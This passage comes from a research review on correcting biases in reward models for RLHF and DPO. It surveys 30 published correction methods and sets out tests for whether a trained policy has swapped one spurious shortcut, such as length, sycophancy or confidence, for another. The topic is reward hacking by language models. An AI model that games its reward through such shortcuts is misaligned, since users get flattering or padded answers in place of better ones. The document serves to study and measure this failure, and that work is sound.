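Lamparth and colleagues applied this standard to 30 published works on correcting biases in RLHF or DPO, and none reported enough evidence to show that its correction succeeded. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the fall appeared only in the best-of-64 re-test. Twelve reported better policies but did not measure the other spurious features, as they would need to do to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not measure whether the policy's quality changed. None of the 30 measured how much confidence the policy expressed in its answers.

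The 30 methods may still be useful. An improved policy is valuable even if another shortcut has become slightly stronger, and the twelve positive results are evidence of improvement. The surveyed papers also could not have followed a standard that did not yet exist. The criticism applies to the stronger claim that a method has removed one bias without moving the policy towards another. For example, PRISM's policy tests measured win rates and length but not sycophancy or tone, so they can show improvement but cannot rule out a shift towards those other biases.

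Some methods address several shortcuts together. Li et al. (2026), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, target length, sycophancy and format, and report better RLHF results on a range of benchmarks. Correcting three shortcuts leaves the policy fewer obvious alternatives. To rule out that the policy has switched to another shortcut, researchers would still need to measure all three in its answers, along with features the method does not target, such as confidence.

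The policy's own answers also need to be checked in DPO, where the change in an answer's log-probability acts as the reward. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Rafailov and colleagues found that this reward correlated only weakly with length on the preference data but substantially on the trained policy's answers. Adding a length penalty made answers shorter, but in 11 of 12 settings with the penalty, length still explained 19–37% of the variation in the reward on the policy's answers.

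### Tests for a convincing study

The main test is to optimise the same reference policy against the original and corrected reward models, then compare the two resulting policies' answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, along with true quality. The judge of quality should not use the same criteria as the reward model, or it may share the reward model's errors. If the correction targets length, researchers should also report the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt.

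The correction may also change the spread of the scores. In the example with five outcomes, removing length lowers the standard deviation of the scores on the test set from 0.87 to 0.71, which has the same effect as raising β from 0.5 to 0.61. A study should report the spread before and after the correction, and ideally repeat the comparison with the corrected scores rescaled to the original spread. The change in spread matters less for GRPO, which rescales the scores.

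If true quality does not improve, researchers should also try weaker corrections. An improvement at half strength would mean the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction is probably removing useful information. In the overcorrection row of the example, quality falls in proportion to the correction's strength, so even a weak correction does harm.

A convincing study would repeat the comparison with at least two reference policies from different families, because the same correction can help one and harm another. It would also fit the correction to answers from more than one source. For example, if a reward model favours extra length only in short answers, a linear correction fitted to short answers will subtract too much from the scores of long ones. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward that curves with length and found that changing only the average length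 in the data used to fit the correction could turn a harmful substitution into a success with a side effect.

Their own GRPO experiment meets only part of this standard, since it used one reference policy and a fixed penalty. Two reward models, two reference policies and four random seeds would require 16 training runs; they ran 12. As a first check, best-of-N takes less compute because researchers can sample the answers once and reuse them for every version of the reward model. However, it optimizes only weakly against the reward model, so it can miss a shortcut that appears only after longer training.
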